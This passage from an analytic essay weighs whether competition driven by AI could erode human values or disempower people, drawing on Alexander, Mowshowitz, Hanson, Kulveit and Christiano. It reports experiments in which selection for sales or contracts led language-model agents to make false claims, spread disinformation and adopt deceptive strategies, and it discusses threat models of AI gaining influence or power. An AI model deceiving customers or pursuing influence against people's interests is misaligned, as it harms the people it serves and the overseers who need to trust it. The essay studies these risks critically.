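| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 | +22% | −6% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 | +71% | +9% |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of misconduct, but some of the increases are tiny. Llama's false product claims rose by about three pitches in 1,024. All of that increase comes from one of GPT-4o's three rounds of checking, and the other two gave the same figure before and after training. The jump in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is much harder to dismiss, but Llama's posts became more accurate under the same training. With a second simulated audience, whose members El and Zou described by age,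 income and similar facts instead of life stories, only populism and false product claims rose consistently.

The experiment is decent evidence that rewarding persuasion can increase deception that nobody asked for. It is weaker evidence about real markets, because the simulated customers never received the product and so could not punish a false description. El and Zou did face one real penalty when OpenAI's training service rejected their election task, but they found no comparable block on sales or social media.

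Boudry restated the objection to Hendrycks in 2026. That October, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, came closer to testing Hendrycks's mechanism. Each market had 20 agents that did arithmetic for pay. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of a successful agent's instructions. The agents knew neither the payment rule nor whether their answers were right, so they could not plan around either. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds in a market that fined agents for wrong answers, and fell from 37 to 10 per cent in one that paid for any answer but charged for length.

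The payment rule determined the direction of change, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. The second market rewarded short answers, not wrong ones, but agents that wrote less also calculated worse. Buyers who pay for one trait can damage another they hadn't considered, which supports Hendrycks's worry that competition can erode what people value. In a third version, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though this change was not statistically significant. The rewriting itself may have favoured more careful instructions, an effect that belongs in the second term of the full Price equation. However, bad arithmetic is very different from ruthlessness, and a real customer would probably notice that nine answers in ten were wrong.

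Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, had agents bid for contracts from a client that could see only what they said about themselves. Six leading models made at least one false claim in 84 per cent or more of single-round sessions, even when their instructions did not give them permission to deceive. Agents then reviewed a session and rewrote their own strategies. In the version that permitted deception, rewriting raised Qwen's success rate from 12 to 56 per cent and made its false claims more frequent. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but a single rewrite is not enough to establish that. Their client also had no way to check claims, which made false ones more likely to win contracts.

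A harsh market could make AI agents already in use behave worse, without any selection for less scrupulous variants. In the simulations of *MemeEconomy* (2026), all ten models showed more misaligned behaviour in economic desperation than in normal conditions, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites a similar finding from a business simulation, in which models as capable as Claude Opus 5 sometimes used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers.

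### What the Pentagon selected for

One buyer, the Pentagon, has penalised Anthropic over limits on its model Claude. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reports that the company sought assurances on these points and the government rejected any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded Claude from its supply chain, which also affected the Pentagon's contractors.

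In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by a 2–1 vote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority opinion notes that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation. The majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supports regulation of AI. In August, a San Francisco court had instead found that the government made a parallel designation in response to the company's public comments about safe use, which violated its right to free speech, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

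If the appeals court is right, a very large buyer rejected a model partly because of its built-in limits, and that buyer's choice favours models with fewer limits. If the government was punishing speech, the case is weaker evidence about which models buyers prefer. Either way, the Pentagon wanted a more obedient system, not a selfish one. The case therefore fits Grace's argument that obedient systems can still do great harm better than it fits Hendrycks's.

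## Moloch, and whether AI removes the limits on competition

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that competition threatens any value that does not help competitors win. Once everyone in a multipolar trap has given up a value to gain an edge, the value is gone and nobody has the edge. The competitors then look for something else to give up, until "human ingenuity cannot possibly figure out a way to make things any worse". Anthropic may face this kind of pressure, since its limits on Claude may have lost it a customer.

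Moloch was an ancient god to whom parents were said to sacrifice their children. Alexander borrows the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and uses it for a process that nobody directs. In one of his examples, the owners of 1,000 fish farms on a lake face the same kind of choice as the pesticide sellers. If every farm runs a filter, each earns $700 a month, and if none does, pollution wipes out their profits. But a filter costs its owner $300 a month and saves that owner only $1.

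The fish farms lose only clean water, but Alexander's larger claim is that such losses accumulate. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that several of his examples do not fit this pattern, since players in a prisoner's dilemma do not give up one value after another. The objection is fair, but Grace's argument requires the pattern to hold only in some important competitions.

### Four limits

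Alexander asks why competition has not already driven everyone down to subsistence. According to the excerpts in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, he gives "three bad reasons" and "one good reason". He calls the three bad because he does not expect them to last.

The first limit on competition is spare resources. People who have more than they need to survive can spend time on art and philosophy until population growth uses up the surplus. Human populations grow slowly, and in rich countries many people choose small families. But minds running on computers could copy themselves as fast as they could find hardware.

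The second is physical limits. A slave owner who starved his slaves or never let them rest would get less work out of them. Alexander imagines an owner with satellite tracking, cheap nutritional drinks and drugs that keep people awake. Such an owner could push people much harder before the cruelty reduced his profits.

Competitors also often win by giving people what they want, as when a company pleases its customers or a politician pleases voters. This third limit holds only while winning depends on doing so. If coffee growers found a pesticide that raised yields but poisoned customers who could not detect it, they could gain an advantage by harming their customers. Alexander expects better propaganda to let politicians win elections without giving voters what they want, and robots to end growers' need for willing workers. *Moloch's Bargain* found a small gap of this kind between making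 sales and serving customers in simulated sales contests.

The good reason is coordination, through governments, unions, social norms and other ways of punishing defectors. Alexander thinks technology could strengthen coordination, but it could also give people ways to trade that no government can trace or stop. A superintelligence might hold more power than everyone else combined, so nobody could make it keep to an agreement. He therefore sees two possible endings, one in which competition consumes everything people value, possibly including consciousness, and one in which people build a superintelligence that protects human values and ends the competition for good.

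These cases are mostly imagined, and they do not show how quickly technology would weaken each limit or whether it would weaken all four at once.

### Shoppers with AI assistants

The AI Impacts example of shoppers who overlook small price differences is more ordinary. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 items a week at $21 each. Its rival charges $20, and the shop spends the extra dollar on sick pay and decent shifts. After that spending it clears $3 an item, or $500 a week after fixed costs of $2,500, so it can lose up to a sixth of its customers without making a loss. If 10 per cent notice the price difference and leave, it still makes $200. If AI assistants lead half of them to switch, it loses $1,000 a week and will soon have to close or cut the sick pay.

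Each customer who switches saves less than 5 per cent. The workers may lose much more, and customers who work in shops may face the same cuts from their own employers.

The assistants could also compare how shops treat their staff. Nintil suggests that people who cared enough about coffee pickers' jobs could buy coffee with a "Fair Employment" label, and AI could make such labels easier to check. But one shopper's extra dollar does almost nothing for the staff, so even shoppers who would like every shop to offer sick pay may each leave others to pay for it. A legal minimum standard would solve the problem more reliably. AI removes some leeway here, but a government could restore it, and the harm is far less serious than extinction.

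### Whether competition is ever that fierce

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Alexander's process would have destroyed everything of value by now if it worked as described. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), he points out that poisons do not keep turning up in coffee, military budgets mostly stay at a reasonable share of the economy, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. He explains this in *Perfect Competition* by arguing that Alexander's conclusion requires perfect competition, which real markets seldom come close to. Under perfect competition, many sellers offer identical products, anyone can enter or leave the market, and everyone knows everything relevant about it.

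Mowshowitz adds that a society that sacrifices everything to short-term advantage does not last. People stop maintaining infrastructure or raising children, and the society collapses at the next shock. Others then replace it with a less ruthless one.

Both points are good replies to despair about the present but weaker replies to Grace, whose premise is that AI will change the conditions. An AI shopping assistant brings a market closer to perfect knowledge, and agents that anyone can copy bring it closer to identical products and free entry. Collapse is also a poor safeguard if the collapsing system is global. Mowshowitz largely concedes this, writing that his answer "won't cut it against an AGI" and that the danger would be much stronger in an advanced, static future where shocks no longer broke up bad systems.

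In standard economics, even perfect competition removes only economic profit, which is any return above what people could get from the next best use of their time and money. How badly people end up therefore depends on their alternatives. If machines did most jobs more cheaply than people, as in Hanson's growth model, workers' alternatives could become very poor.

### Hanson's defence of competition

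Robin Hanson views competition much more favorably. In a reply to Alexander on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that it has shaped life for four billion years without destroying all value, and that most creatures with brains so far seem to have had lives worth living. At the largest scales, he writes, competition has been "our only robust solution to system rot and suicide". A failing company or country can lose out to a better one, but a world government would have no rival to replace it if it decayed. It might also stop people from settling distant places that it could not easily control. Hanson thinks that putting a single superintelligent AI in charge would carry similar dangers, and that building it would add enormous risks.

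This is a strong objection to Alexander's remedy. It is weaker against limited agreements, such as a ban on one weapon or a shared safety standard, because countries that sign them can still compete in everything else. An international inspectorate could decay too, but its member countries could leave or replace it.

Hanson's historical record is also weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because for almost all of that time the winners were living things that needed to stay healthy, and later people who needed other people. He accepts that competition also changed what the winners valued, and expects this to continue until descendants value reproduction directly. He calls modest "value drift" good enough, such as descendants who communicate by text and lose much of their interest in music. Alexander would count a large enough change as a catastrophe. So they disagree partly about which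 futures are bad, and evidence about competition cannot settle that.

### Whether AI might ease competition

A different objection, from AI Impacts, is that AI could also make destructive competition milder, and it is not obvious that this effect would be smaller than the harmful one. For example, AI could ease arms races by giving the rivals better information. Nuclear deterrence could become more or less stable if AI agents helped states respond to attacks.

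In the arms game from the first section, a state would hold back only if it was at least two-thirds sure that its rival would too. If AI defences made the state less vulnerable and raised its payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1, it would need to be only half sure. But if an automated response could turn a false alarm into a war before anyone checked it, every state would be in more danger, including those that had held back. Whether AI makes states safer depends on which systems they build, and a state may choose the faster system because it expects its rival to do so.

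Current efforts at coordination offer some evidence about which effect is stronger. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as voluntary. Voluntary commitments with outside auditors can work in an assurance game but are much less useful in a prisoner's dilemma.

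State laws bind every large developer they cover, so a careful one does not lose ground by complying. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must report critical incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). But these laws mainly require disclosure and do not set a level of safety. New York's maximum first fine is also less than 0.2 per cent of a covered company's yearly revenue, which may be far less than the company could gain by breaking the rules.

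Coordination between states is further behind. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the text. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reported that governments had not decided whether the rules would be binding, and that the United States and Russia had both resisted binding ones. The Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, 2026), about a year before the draft rules are due.

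So governments can coordinate on AI, and have done so fastest where one authority can compel every competitor in its jurisdiction. No such authority governs the rivalry most likely to involve weapons. None of these examples shows that AI has made agreement easier, although AI tools for monitoring compliance might in the future.

A critic on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI risk, makes the broader objection that this is a generic "force multiplier" argument. The critic says that AI, like electricity, amplifies everything people do, and that anyone could predict a catastrophe by combining a human problem with a powerful technology. This is a reasonable objection to the two premises in Grace's list. If AI strengthened weapons, inspectors, salespeople and regulators equally, it is hard to see why disaster would become more likely. The argument needs a relevant difference between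 AI and electricity. One candidate is that electric machines still needed people to design, run and pay for them, whereas advanced AI might not.

### Institutions that no longer need people

This difference also matters for the objection about scale. AI Impacts observes that worse competition would be bad but not obviously an existential risk, and adds, "We do not know of a case where the outcome is that bad." If competition had ever caused human extinction, nobody would be here to record it. But the record includes many wars, famines and collapsed states from which humanity recovered, so proponents of the argument have to explain why AI would make recovery less likely.

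*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed explanation. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and boycotting, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. It describes the second reason as easy to miss because nobody has ever seen it absent. Even a dictatorship has some reason to keep its people educated and healthy if it needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Oppressive systems of the past still relied on people, which limited how badly they could treat them before collapsing.

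Competition could remove that dependence through a series of individually reasonable decisions. Suppose a company lets AI choose its suppliers, and the AI chooses faster and better than its managers did. Rivals that require human approval lose business, so they drop the requirement. AI workers can be copied, do not need years of training, and may not be subject to the payroll taxes and labour rules that make people expensive to employ. Young people then stop training for jobs that AI may soon do, which leaves employers with even fewer skilled people to hire.

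The effects then spread beyond the labour market. Pay for work makes up about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. If wages shrank and nothing replaced them, companies would have less reason to make what people want. Governments would come to rely on taxes from AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies that had grown rich from AI could use some of the money to lobby against any attempt to slow the process.

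AI could also remove a limit on how harmful ideas become. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to die out with their communities. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive without human followers, and so could do people much more harm.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well on capital income or state payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because maintaining the supply chains they depend on is no longer profitable. Either could be existential, but only absolute disempowerment leads directly towards extinction.

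This is a better answer to the objection about scale than Alexander's, because it explains how ordinary competition could remove a particular limit without any superintelligence seizing power. It is still a scenario, though, and its weakest step is probably the claim that people who become economically irrelevant would also become politically helpless. People would still have votes, property and armies under their command when their wages began to fall, and they would have strong reasons to use them. Oil states are a rough comparison. Some governments funded by oil pay little attention to their citizens, but Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. However, Norway was already democratic when it found the oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to run the country.

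A later paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), describes the scenario as a chain of events in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they finally cannot afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the chain, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. This makes the catastrophe look more preventable, since a government could support people with payments even if it could not save their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the government may not stay willing to pay.

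*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment might lead to riots, bans or a fall in consumer spending, any of which could interrupt that progress by cutting off the investment AI companies depend on. To stop people from losing power, the interruption would have to start while the companies still needed human customers and political permission, and it would have to last.

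### Whether people could copy the winning strategy

If AI systems served their owners faithfully, people might be able to keep up with any competitor. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a world in which people control 99 per cent of resources and an AI system with its own goals controls 1 per cent. People with aligned AI could copy whatever that system does to gain influence. They could divide their resources into 99 equal parts and use each one as effectively as the rival uses its own. By symmetry, each part should end up with as much influence as the rival, so people should keep about 99 per cent of all influence. They would not need to decide in advance how to use it.

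The first requirement is aligned AI that is as good at gaining influence as unaligned AI. A commenter doubts that AI can be both aligned and this good at gaining influence. An AI system that respects its owner's day-to-day wishes may have to abandon a winning plan because the owner does not understand it, whereas a system with its own goals would carry the plan out.

Copying can also fail if one side cares more about avoiding destruction. In an example from the online discussion, two equally strong sides take turns choosing whether to use a weapon that has a 60 per cent chance of bringing its user outright victory and a 40 per cent chance of destroying both. If neither uses it, each has an even chance of winning. The second side values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0, so it would use the weapon, which is worth 1.8 to it, rather than accept an even chance worth 1.5. The first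 side values its own victory at 3, its rival's at 2 and destruction at 0. Using the weapon first is worth 1.8 to it, and waiting for the rival to use it is worth 1.2. Although it has the same weapon, its best choice is to surrender immediately, which is worth 2.

In Alexander's account, values disappear because people copy the winner. If the winning strategy is to stop spending on sick pay, art or safety, people who copy it keep their share of influence but give up some of what they wanted that influence for. They could plan to resume that spending later, but this works only if the contest ends or they gain enough of a lead to relax.

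Even if copying works, it protects only the share that people start with, and the 99 per cent in Christiano's example could belong to very few people. Someone who lives on wages has little capital for an aligned AI system to defend.
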